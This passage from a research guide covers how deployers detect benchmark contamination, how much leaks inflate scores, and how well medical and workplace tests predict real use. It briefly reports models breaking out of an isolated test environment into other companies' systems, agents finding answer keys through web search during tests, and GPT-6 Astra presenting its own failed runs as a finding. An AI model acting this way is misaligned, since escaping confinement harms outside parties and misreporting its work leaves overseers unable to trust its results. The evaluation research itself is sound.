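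The guarantee holds only if the published order is random. A file sorted by topic or containing numbered items breaks it, and Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) ran the same test on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every open model it tried except the base version of Google's Gemma. A natural order in the files could also produce so broad a result, so this is worth checking first. The test also can't detect exam questions scattered across a student forum, because their order is lost. Finally, the tester needs the probability of every token in a supplied text, which few commercial APIs return, although the title of Oren and colleagues' paper refers to "black box" models.

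*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method that measures the share of exam questions a model finds less probable when another question from the same exam precedes them. If this happens for 85 questions out of 100, the exam's CoDeC score is 85%. A model usually predicts a question better after seeing another from the same exam, because it picks up the format and style. A model trained on the exam has already learned the style, and the extra question may disrupt its recall.

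On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. The unseen datasets were newer, so differences in date and style may have made them easier to separate. But when the researchers trained four models further on chosen datasets, the CoDeC scores rose above 90% every time. They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, though some reach 60%, so it helps to compare several models on the same dataset.

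A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the exam was in the training data, since practice questions that imitate the exam can have a similar effect. This matters little to the hospital, because such questions can inflate an exam score too. The larger obstacle is again access, because CoDeC needs token probabilities.

### Probes that need only text

A deployer with ordinary API access can try guided completion. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu give the model a benchmark's name, the relevant part of it (such as the test set), and the opening of a question from that part, then ask it to supply the rest. An exact or nearly exact copy suggests that the question was in the training data, and consistent copying across a sample suggests that the whole set was. Their *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025) turns the task into multiple choice, where the model must pick out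 the original question from among altered versions.

As with the clinic letters, a long verbatim copy of an exam is evidence that the model has seen it, but failing to produce one doesn't show that it hasn't. The model may have declined to recite the exam, or may remember the answers but not the wording. Oren and colleagues also note that the method has no known false positive rate.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, found a way to make a comparison like CoDeC's from text output alone. The tester picks a point in a document, gives the model the real text up to that point, and notes whether the next token it produces is the right one. The tester then repeats the query with excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front. The added context may correct a wrong prediction (a help), spoil a right one (a hurt), or make no difference. The score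 is the share of changes that were for the worse:

score = hurts / (helps + hurts)

In one example, a small Pythia model continued a patent text from its training data. The context hurt 11 predictions and helped 2, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. On a patent text from 2025, which the model could not have trained on, the context hurt 1 prediction and helped 10, for a score of 0.09.

Only about one position in ten changes, so testing every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues test at most 16 positions per document. They choose positions where the preceding words also occur in the added context, because the context is most likely to matter there. Testing 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 API calls (100 × 16 × 2).

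Across 11 open base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, the method separated the datasets each model had trained on from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952. Three earlier text-only methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.73, and CoDeC, which has more access to the model, reached 0.961. With thresholds set on other models, the new method detected 116 of 129 training datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones, 6 of them from the same collection of patents. It is a test for whole datasets, and its AUC on single documents was only 0.780.

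Here too the unseen datasets were newer than the models, and a simple classifier that read only the text could partly distinguish them from the seen datasets, with an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore trained copies of 14 open models on random selections from 16 newer datasets, so that age and style could not reveal which datasets a copy had seen. The method's AUC fell to 0.858, which suggests that it responds to real exposure but that the headline figure may be somewhat too high.

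### The results on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tested five commercial models through their APIs: Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, and Kimi K2.6. The five audits cost at most $133 in total, and none produced a usable answer.

The method requires a model to continue a text, but a commercial assistant replies to it. The researchers therefore used *prefill*, a feature that lets the tester write the beginning of the assistant's reply. The Claude models mostly replied anyway. Without the added context, about 93% of their outputs were in the voice of an assistant, and the right token appeared at only about 1% of positions. A changed prediction usually meant that the model had switched between continuing and replying. Claude Opus 4.5 got the maximum score of 1.00 on a set of maths problems because three predictions changed in a single document. Lau and colleagues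 do not count the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

The scores for DeepSeek and Kimi barely distinguished old texts from new ones. On Kimi K2.6, Wikipedia text from the Pile, which almost any developer would have had, scored 0.49, and Reddit posts from 2026, used as a control, scored 0.46. MMLU has been public for more than five years, but it scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models. On DeepSeek-V3 it scored 0.25, while the two controls scored 0.48 and 0.52. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that MMLU was less familiar to the model than material from 2026.

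A more likely explanation is that the signal shrinks as models improve. The score depends entirely on predictions that change when context is added. If a model already predicts 98% of 1,600 tokens correctly without context, adding context can correct at most 32 predictions, and it will seldom change a correct prediction made with high confidence. The score then depends on only a few tokens. Strong models predict familiar text well whether or not they have memorised it, so the method becomes less sensitive on the well-known benchmarks that a deployer most wants to check.

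CoDeC's results are open to a similar doubt. When Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models, most scored well below the range that suggests contamination. The largest scored very low, which the researchers took as a sign that larger models generalise better. But a larger model may also be better at using an extra question, which would lower its score even if it had trained on the benchmark.

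Detection methods can also fail on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested ten detection methods on them. In one model, contamination raised scores by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six benchmarks, and several methods could detect it at first. After further training, the methods lost much of their power, but the scores stayed inflated. When the researchers contaminated models that could already reason well, most methods did little better than guessing. A developer could therefore inflate a score, deliberately or not, and still pass an audit for contamination. Lau's method kept most of its accuracy on open models after ordinary post-training, but those were not modern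 reasoning models.

A positive result from a probe can be informative, especially if it is a long verbatim completion, but a negative result on a current commercial model provides almost no information. Probing is also likely to get harder for the hospital, since some providers have withdrawn prefill for their newer models.

### Comparing scores instead

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) tests for inflation directly, without examining the training data. It defines a model as contaminated if the model does better on a benchmark than its results on a similar reference benchmark would predict. The reference can be a reworded version of the same questions, a set of new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill.

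A simple drop in score proves nothing, because the reference may be harder. The tester therefore runs some 20 other models on both benchmarks and fits a curve, H, that converts a reference score into the expected score on the original. The inflation is

δ = actual score − H(reference score)

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Based on other models' results, it would be expected to score 37% on the original benchmark, but it scores 72%, so δ, the gap between the actual and expected scores, is 35 points. Resampling both the questions and the reference models shows how easily chance could have produced a gap that large.

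Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on dozens of small models they had deliberately contaminated. It detected 89% of the models whose advantage disappeared when the wording changed, and 98% of those whose advantage disappeared on new questions. It also flagged several popular models of the time, including Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B.

All of this needs only scores, so the hospital could do it. But it would have to pay for thousands of answers from about 20 models, and the curve would be least reliable for the strongest model because there are few comparable models. If most of the reference models had trained on the same exam, their inflated scores would be built into the curve and the test would miss the problem.

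| Probe | What it looks for | What the tester needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question order (Oren and colleagues) | Preference for the published order | Token probabilities | Copies that don't keep the order; fewer than about four copies |
| CoDeC (Zawalski and colleagues) | Questions that become less probable after a similar one | Token probabilities | Can't tell the exam from close imitations |
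| Guided completion (*Time Travel in LLMs*) | Verbatim recall | Text output | Anything the model can't or won't recite |
| Changed predictions (Lau and colleagues) | Context that spoils right predictions | Text output and prefill | Strong models on familiar text |
| Reference benchmark (Dekoninck and colleagues) | A score higher than expected | Scores for this and about 20 other models | Inflation that the other models share |

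### How much exposure raises a score

To measure the effect of a leak directly, a researcher needs two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on the test. Singh built such pairs for *LeakScale*.

The first step was to write questions that nobody could answer without inside information. Each is a small programming task with one value missing, such as "return the records whose value is at least __", with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. In half of the tasks, the options are random codes that stand for such values. A private registry links a unique key, printed in the question, to the right option. Nothing in the task hints at the link, so a model without access to the registry has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Before testing any model, Singh ran the program with each of the four options and kept the task only if one option passed every check and each of the others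 failed at least a quarter of them.

There were 2,048 such tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Singh divided each half into two groups, A and B, and trained two *adapters* for each model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model without changing the original ones. Adapter A learned the registry entries for group A, and adapter B those for group B. They otherwise received the same kind and amount of training. Every task therefore has an exposed result and an unexposed one, and the effect of the leak is the average difference:

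effect = mean over tasks of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter)

Because each task serves as its own comparison, the result can't be due to the leaked tasks being easier.

| Model | Tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | After rewording | After renaming tables or fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
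| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

All the gains are statistically clear, and rewording the tasks hardly reduced them. The effect was not consistently larger for the larger model or for either language, so a deployer has no standard correction to subtract from an advertised score.

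In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost no more problems than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Even a single copy led most of the models to assign noticeably higher probabilities to the solutions, so exposure can change a model's probabilities without affecting its score.

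When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores of even heavily contaminated models fell back to nearly zero. This result probably differs from that of *LeakScale* because the models had learned different things. Schaeffer's tiny models had memorised strings of text, often hundreds of tokens long, and failed to reproduce them when the opening changed. Singh's adapters had learned a link between a key and a value, and the reworded tasks still contained the key.

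Whether a memorised answer survives rewording may depend on the pharmacy question. "Which of these antibiotics raises the effect of warfarin?" has a short answer that a model can recall however the question is paraphrased, whereas a long dose calculation is closer to a MATH solution. If a model scores as well on a reworded exam, the hospital can rule out the crudest kind of memorisation but not the kind that *LeakScale* measured.

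### From small models to commercial ones

Neither experiment resembles the accidental contamination of a commercial model. Singh trained the adapters on each leaked record 32 times, at the end of training and in a small dataset, where the record would have the most effect. Singh cautions that the results do not estimate the average effect of leaks from the web. The size of the gains also depends on settings such as how much weight the adapter gets and how random the sampling is.

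In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, 100 copies of the test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of what the largest model trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 2% would be over 140,000 copies, which would not happen by accident. But larger models memorise from fewer repetitions, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the benefit of a given number of copies grew with model size and that extra training on fresh text reduced it. It isn't clear how these effects balance out in a model thousands of times larger.

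The direction of the effect is well established, but its size in a commercial model is unknown. A little algebra shows how much that matters. Let a be the share of exam questions that the model would get right without any leak, and g the share of the remaining questions that it gets right only because of the leak. Then

advertised accuracy = a + (1 − a) × g

advertised error rate = (1 − a) × (1 − g)

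In *LeakScale*, g was between about 4% and 14%. If the same range held for the hospital's model, its advertised error rate of 6% would correspond to a true rate of between 6.3% and 7%, a difference hardly worth worrying about. If g were 80%, as it might be after heavy exposure, the true rate would be 30%.

The same formula shows why a high score is less reassuring than it seems. Expected harm to patients depends on the error rate, which is five times as high at 90% accuracy as at 98%, even though the scores differ by only 8 points.

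### New, private and dated questions

Since the hospital can't establish g from outside, its best course is to use questions that the model can't have trained on. It can look for regularly refreshed benchmarks such as LiveBench, which draws on recent sources. It can also ask someone to write questions and keep them private, or compare the model's results on questions from before and after its training data ends. Li and Flanigan made that last comparison in *Task Contamination* for GPT-3 models and several open ones. Allowing for difficulty, they found that the models did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones.

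Newer tests are also somewhat more likely to distinguish well between the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 could no longer do so. The rate was about 55% for benchmarks more than five years old and 43% for those less than two years old.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which answers can reach a model and argues that a private test set closes only the first. The examples in the table are adapted to the hospital.

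| Route | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaks | Past exam papers are on the web | Keeping the questions private |
| The source leaks | A private question retells a published case report | Unpublished cases, or questions that combine several sources |
| The outcome becomes known | The model has to predict a drug's withdrawal, but its data includes the news | Events later than the training data |
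| The pattern is familiar | A new dose calculation follows a standard template | Changing names and numbers, adding irrelevant details, and comparing scores |
| The model finds the answer during the test | A web search brings up the answer key | Blocking pages, logging searches and reading the transcripts |

Whether the second route is a problem depends on what the hospital wants to test. If the model only needs to state a blood thinner's interactions, it doesn't matter that it learned them from the official leaflet. But when the hospital is testing whether the model can diagnose a patient, a question based on a published case report may test only whether the model remembers the report.

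New questions also tend to differ in difficulty from old ones. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists write 200 questions in the style of the licensing exam and the model scores 86% instead of the advertised 94%. The exam score may have been inflated, or the pharmacists may have written harder questions. To help tell which, the hospital can give both sets to a few other models or to its own staff. If their scores also drop by about 8 points, difficulty is the likelier explanation. Small differences will remain uncertain, because a score of 86% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

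Web search can leak test material to a model even when the questions were written after its training data was collected. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number, which steers the model towards pages about the test. In the next, the model finds material that reveals the context of a question and narrows the search for an answer. In the worst, the model finds the question with its answer and only has to copy the answer.

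Angulo and colleagues stress that this kind of contamination is specific to a particular run of a test. A benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance, because it depends on whether the model had web access during the run and what it found. A deployer reading an advertised score therefore needs to know whether search was on. In an extreme case in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. Accounts differ on whether they obtained the answers.

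If the portal assistant will use search when it talks to patients, it makes more sense for the hospital to leave search on in its own tests, block the pages where the questions or answers appear, and record every page the model opens. With search off, the hospital would be testing a different system from the one patients will use.

Private questions also become less reliable with use. To test a model through an API, the hospital has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and only the contract determines whether the developer may keep them or train on them. The hospital doesn't need to send the answers, but someone with the questions can often work them out.

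Reusing test questions can inflate a score even if none of them leaked. If the hospital tries 30 versions of its instructions to the model on the same 200 questions and keeps the best, some of the improvement will be luck that doesn't carry over to new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues count this kind of selection as contamination too, since it has the same effect on the score. The hospital can avoid this by adjusting its system on one set of questions and keeping another set unused until everything else is final.

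## How well do tests in the deployer's own field predict performance in use?

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists write new exam questions and keep them private, and the model answers 94% of them correctly. Leaked answers can no longer explain the score, but the model may still give patients poor answers. This is a question of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

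A licensing exam works reasonably well for people because candidates usually have other skills that it doesn't test. A pharmacist who can calculate a dose on paper has usually also trained with patients, and will often notice when a caller sounds confused or has left something out. A language model can pass the exam without these skills. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that benchmarks such as MedQA, a popular set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, capture factual recall more than usefulness in practice.

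A domain audit comes closer by testing the model under the conditions in which it will be used. The hospital defines the use, collects real cases, decides how the answers will be scored and by whom, and alters the inputs to see which changes cause errors. It then watches people use the model and runs it alongside the current service without acting on its answers. Few published tests go that far. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data.

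### Choosing cases and scoring answers

The hospital could define the use as answering adult patients' questions about medicines on their own record, and directing every possible overdose to emergency help in the first reply. This definition is more useful than "helping patients with their medicines", which almost any test result would seem to satisfy. Before testing, the pharmacists can write down which errors count and how many would stop the launch.

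McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive cases to get a realistic mix of clear and doubtful ones. The hospital could use every question about medicines that reached the portal in two weeks of March, with spelling mistakes left in. The model should see only what was available when the patient wrote, because a pharmacist's later note ("advised to skip the dose") would give away the answer. Two weeks might produce 500 questions but only about five possible overdoses. The pharmacists can add older overdose questions, then give all the overdose questions together their true weight of 1% when they calculate expected harm.

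*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from the records of one Shanghai hospital. It has 2,263 items in 13 tasks, from writing admission notes to managing emergencies. Li and colleagues kept distracting details in the cases but dropped records with unresolved contradictions or too little information. Dropping those records makes the answers easier to defend, but it also removes some of the cases a model is most likely to get wrong in use. Patients writing to the portal will sometimes forget to name the drug, so the hospital should keep such questions in its own test and count a request for the missing fact as the right answer.

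Sixteen cardiologists wrote the reference answers for *CardioBench* and broke them into key points, and two senior colleagues checked the work. Each of a model's open-ended answers then received two scores, one for the share of key points it covered and one for its overall clinical quality. The two scores differed by about 50 points on communication with patients, emergency treatment and treatment planning. A fluent answer can make a good overall impression while omitting a required warning, so the pharmacists should at least list the points that every safe answer must include.

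They should also check that they agree with one another. Suppose two pharmacists each mark 90% of the answers as acceptable and give the same verdict on 86%. That sounds good, but two people marking at random at those rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

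Two pharmacists mark 100 answers. They both reject 3 and disagree about 14. The hospital doesn't have an error rate until they work out why they disagree. Language models can help with the marking, but McKinney and colleagues advise having people review a sample of the results.

A model can also answer the same question differently on different tries, because its word choice is partly random. Two models could each score 95% on a single try, one by always answering the same 95% of questions correctly and failing the rest, the other by having a 95% chance of being right on each try at any question. If every question is asked five times, the first model answers 95% of them correctly all five times, and the second only about 77% (0.95⁵).

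If each patient asks once and all errors are equally serious, the two models do the same expected harm. But the hospital can find the questions that the first model gets wrong and block them. The second model's errors could occur on any question, including one about an overdose that it answered correctly in testing. If the model fails such a question one time in ten, a single try will miss the problem 90% of the time, while ten tries will reveal it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs for each case. The hospital should use the live portal's settings for these runs, since settings that reduce randomness would make the model look more consistent than it will be for patients.

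Local testing takes staff and money. Bielick and colleagues report that 61% of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models tested their accuracy locally and 44% tested them for bias. Well-resourced health systems were more likely to run these tests than rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas.

### Disturbing the inputs

A model may reach the right answer for a reason that will not hold in use. A tester can check for this by changing a question and seeing whether the model responds as it should. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with two medical benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA, named after the journals. Each multiple-choice question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash.

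The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each change. The lower rows use 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the image, and the last row uses 40 questions whose answers depend on particular visual features.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 87 → 83 | 85 → 75 | 85 → 83 | 80 → 78 | 70 → 69 |
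| Image removed, NEJM | 81 → 68 | 80 → 65 | 81 → 67 | 76 → 66 | 67 → 37 |
| Image removed, questions that need it | 66 → 38 | 67 → 37 | 62 → 38 | 59 → 34 | 46 → 3 |
| Options reordered, no image | 38 → 32 | 37 → 33 | 38 → 31 | 34 → 34 | 3 → 1 |
| Options reordered, with image | 66 → 71 | 67 → 70 | 62 → 64 | 59 → 55 | 46 → 47 |
| Wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, no image | 38 → 20 | 37 → 17 | 38 → 20 | 34 → 17 | 3 → 2 |
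| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 83 → 52 | 81 → 48 | 77 → 53 | 72 → 38 | 37 → 42 |

A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current models perform.

The JAMA results show a weakness in the benchmark more than in the models. If GPT-5 loses only four points when the images are removed, most of the questions don't test whether it can read an image. The benchmark score could easily mislead a hospital choosing a model for radiology.

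Four of the models scored between 34% and 38% without the image on questions that need it, where guessing would give 20%. A doctor forced to guess might also beat 20% by picking common diseases, but the models' accuracy fell to about chance when Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions. This suggests that the original set of options was a clue. The models may also have memorised some of the questions, many of which are public. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the safest response in a clinic, but ordinary scoring counts it as an error.

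The results with swapped images are harder to interpret. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%, but a model that ignored the new images and kept its old answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was using the images at least some of the time. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

Some models were also asked to explain their reasoning, and they supported some correct answers with descriptions of things that weren't in the image. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the right information.

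For the portal, the pharmacists could change real questions in two ways. Misspelling the drug's name or reordering the details should not change the advice. Changing the patient from an adult to a toddler, or adding kidney disease to the record, should often change it. A model that gives the same dose to the adult and the toddler has failed, even if one of the answers matches the answer key.

### When members of the public use the model

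The tests discussed so far gave the model ready-made questions. In use, patients decide what to type and what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested how much these choices matter.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care, and named the conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups completed 600 scenarios.

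The models alone, given the full text of the scenarios, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned model chose the right level of care about as often as those using the models, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

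In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

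Even when the models suggested the right condition, participants often didn't choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted how users did. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

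They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario didn't predict the human ones. If the two matched perfectly, 10 extra points in the simulation would go with 10 extra points among people, a slope of 1. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care. With ten scenarios per model these slopes are imprecise, but they give the hospital no reason to rely on simulated patients instead of recruiting real ones.

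The participants weren't ill, and they were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone with a real sudden headache might describe it more carefully, or panic and leave out more. The trial also ran from August to October 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms and at saying which explanation is most likely. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. The hospital therefore can't use the trial to predict how patients would do with a current model, but it can copy the design with its own patients, questions about medicines, and a comparison group that uses the existing service.

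### Running beside current practice

In a silent run, the model receives real questions as they arrive, but only the evaluators see its answers. Staff reply to the questions as usual, and the hospital compares the two sets of answers. The model's errors can't harm anyone, and the cases are as current and as messy as they will be after launch. McKinney and colleagues place this step between tests on past records and a randomised comparison with routine care.

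Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, ran a similar study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined patients, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after reading feedback from GPT-4 (the model is identified in Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). The patient received neither version. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits and included laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

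The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little difference. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the model's feedback lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The share of plans that omitted a needed medicine fell by only 2.5 points, from 38%.

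The results for laboratory tests were mixed too. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who didn't need them, but more unneeded tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They missed about as many real cases as before.

The verdict depended on who judged the plans. Three academic doctors who had not seen the patients reviewed the written plans for 59 cases. By their count, the model's help cut the share of plans with an error from 63% to about 48%. The physicians who had treated those patients found a drop of under 4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose the 59 cases for large or changing estimates of harm, so the cases were not typical, but both groups judged the same plans.

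Much of the disagreement seems to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors valued the extra treatment more highly. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have had reason to doubt that those patients would benefit from more aggressive treatment. Either way, if the hospital's pharmacists score answers from the text alone, they may give credit for advice that the patient could not follow.

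Putting a person in charge did not filter out the bad advice either. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They followed the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than would be expected by chance.

A silent run can test only a chatbot's first reply, because the patient never sees it and so can't answer a follow-up question, misunderstand the advice or ignore it. To learn whether patients end up better off, the hospital needs a randomised comparison, perhaps starting with routine questions and a pharmacist checking each answer.

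A trial in Kenyan primary care randomised the use of an AI support tool across 16 clinics and followed more than 9,600 patients, according to the medical news outlet ReachMD. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better records, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% under standard care. If the two groups were of similar size, the margin of error on that difference is at least 0.6 percentage points, so the tool may have had a small benefit or done a small amount of harm. The trial does show that clinicians' decisions can look better without a visible improvement in patient outcomes.

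### How much of the gap could a better test close?

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these come from unstated assumptions that connect a test to its intended use. They distinguish *task assumptions* about the conversation, for example that users supply all the relevant facts, from *outcome assumptions* about what happens afterwards, for example that people follow good advice. Testers can check task assumptions by collecting real conversations, and can improve the benchmark if the assumptions prove false. No benchmark can check outcome assumptions, because the necessary data lies outside the conversation.

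Raman and colleagues propose that benchmarks come with a card stating their assumptions, so that a deployer can mark which of them hold in its own setting. The marked card for the hospital's pharmacy exam might look like this.

| | Pharmacy exam | Patient portal | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions? | Pharmacists | Patients and carers | Task |
| Are all the facts there? | Yes | Often not | Task |
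| How long is the exchange? | One message | A conversation | Task |
| Who makes the decision? | The model picks an option | The patient | Outcome |
| What counts as success? | The right option | The patient takes the medicine safely | Outcome |

They then tried to measure how much each assumption contributed to the gap in Bean's trial. In symbols, the gap is roughly the sum of a term Γ for each assumption a:

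performance in use − performance on the benchmark ≈ Σₐ Γₐ

The models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time. This fell to 83% with single messages written by patients instead of doctors, to 64% with whole conversations, and to 34% in the final answers of real users. Task assumptions therefore account for the first 31 points of the drop, and outcome assumptions for the other 30. By this estimate, even an excellent benchmark would have revealed only about half of the drop.

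The split is useful, but Raman and colleagues note that each assumption's contribution depends on the order in which one relaxes them. Scoring also differed, because a model got credit if any of its suggestions in a conversation was right, while users put forward fewer conditions and so had fewer chances. Some of the last 30 points may come from the models presenting their suggestions as a short list in which most items were wrong. A model that stated the most likely explanation first might close part of that gap even if people behaved the same way, but the hospital would still need to test this with real users.

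Raman and colleagues also say that badly designed benchmarks do not cause the gap, but the other studies fit this claim less well. Gu and colleagues showed that models can mostly pass JAMA, a test of image reading, without the images, which is a design flaw. In the Nigerian clinics, the model's own advice was part of the problem. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Its feedback improved when it received the symptoms the physician had recorded, but only enough to close a small part of the distance between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The Kenyan result is the clearest example of a failed outcome assumption, since decisions improved but treatment failures did not fall.

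### What a deployer's own tasks add

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that deployers choosing between models will find overall standing on public benchmarks a weak guide to how well a model will do their organisation's work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, described in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and also tests models on its own staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

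Epoch graded the models' work against the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. They stress that a 65% score is still a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A grader who read only the write-up might have missed the mistake.

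Mantell and Stewart note that the index placed GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 that month, although the two had the same average on Epoch's own tasks. Epoch later tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. Deployers therefore can't treat a top ranking on a combined index as a sign that a model is ready for their work.

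An overall ranking can also hide a weakness in one field. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested recent models on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks it made with 14 specialist partners. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

The overall winner on GDPx may not be the best model for a law firm. Law is one of its 11 fields, but an even split would give each field only about 19 tasks, and the firm may handle only commercial leases. The firm would learn more by testing the model on its own closed files, where later events showed which clause caused the dispute. It could give the model each lease as it stood before the dispute, without the later letters, and ask for the main risks. In some files, it could remove a schedule that the lease refers to and check whether the model points out that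 it is missing. It could then give the same leases to junior lawyers, half of them working with the model and half without, and count how many of the clauses that caused disputes each group finds.

A model can also do well on a deployer's own tests. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The group now partly automates that work.

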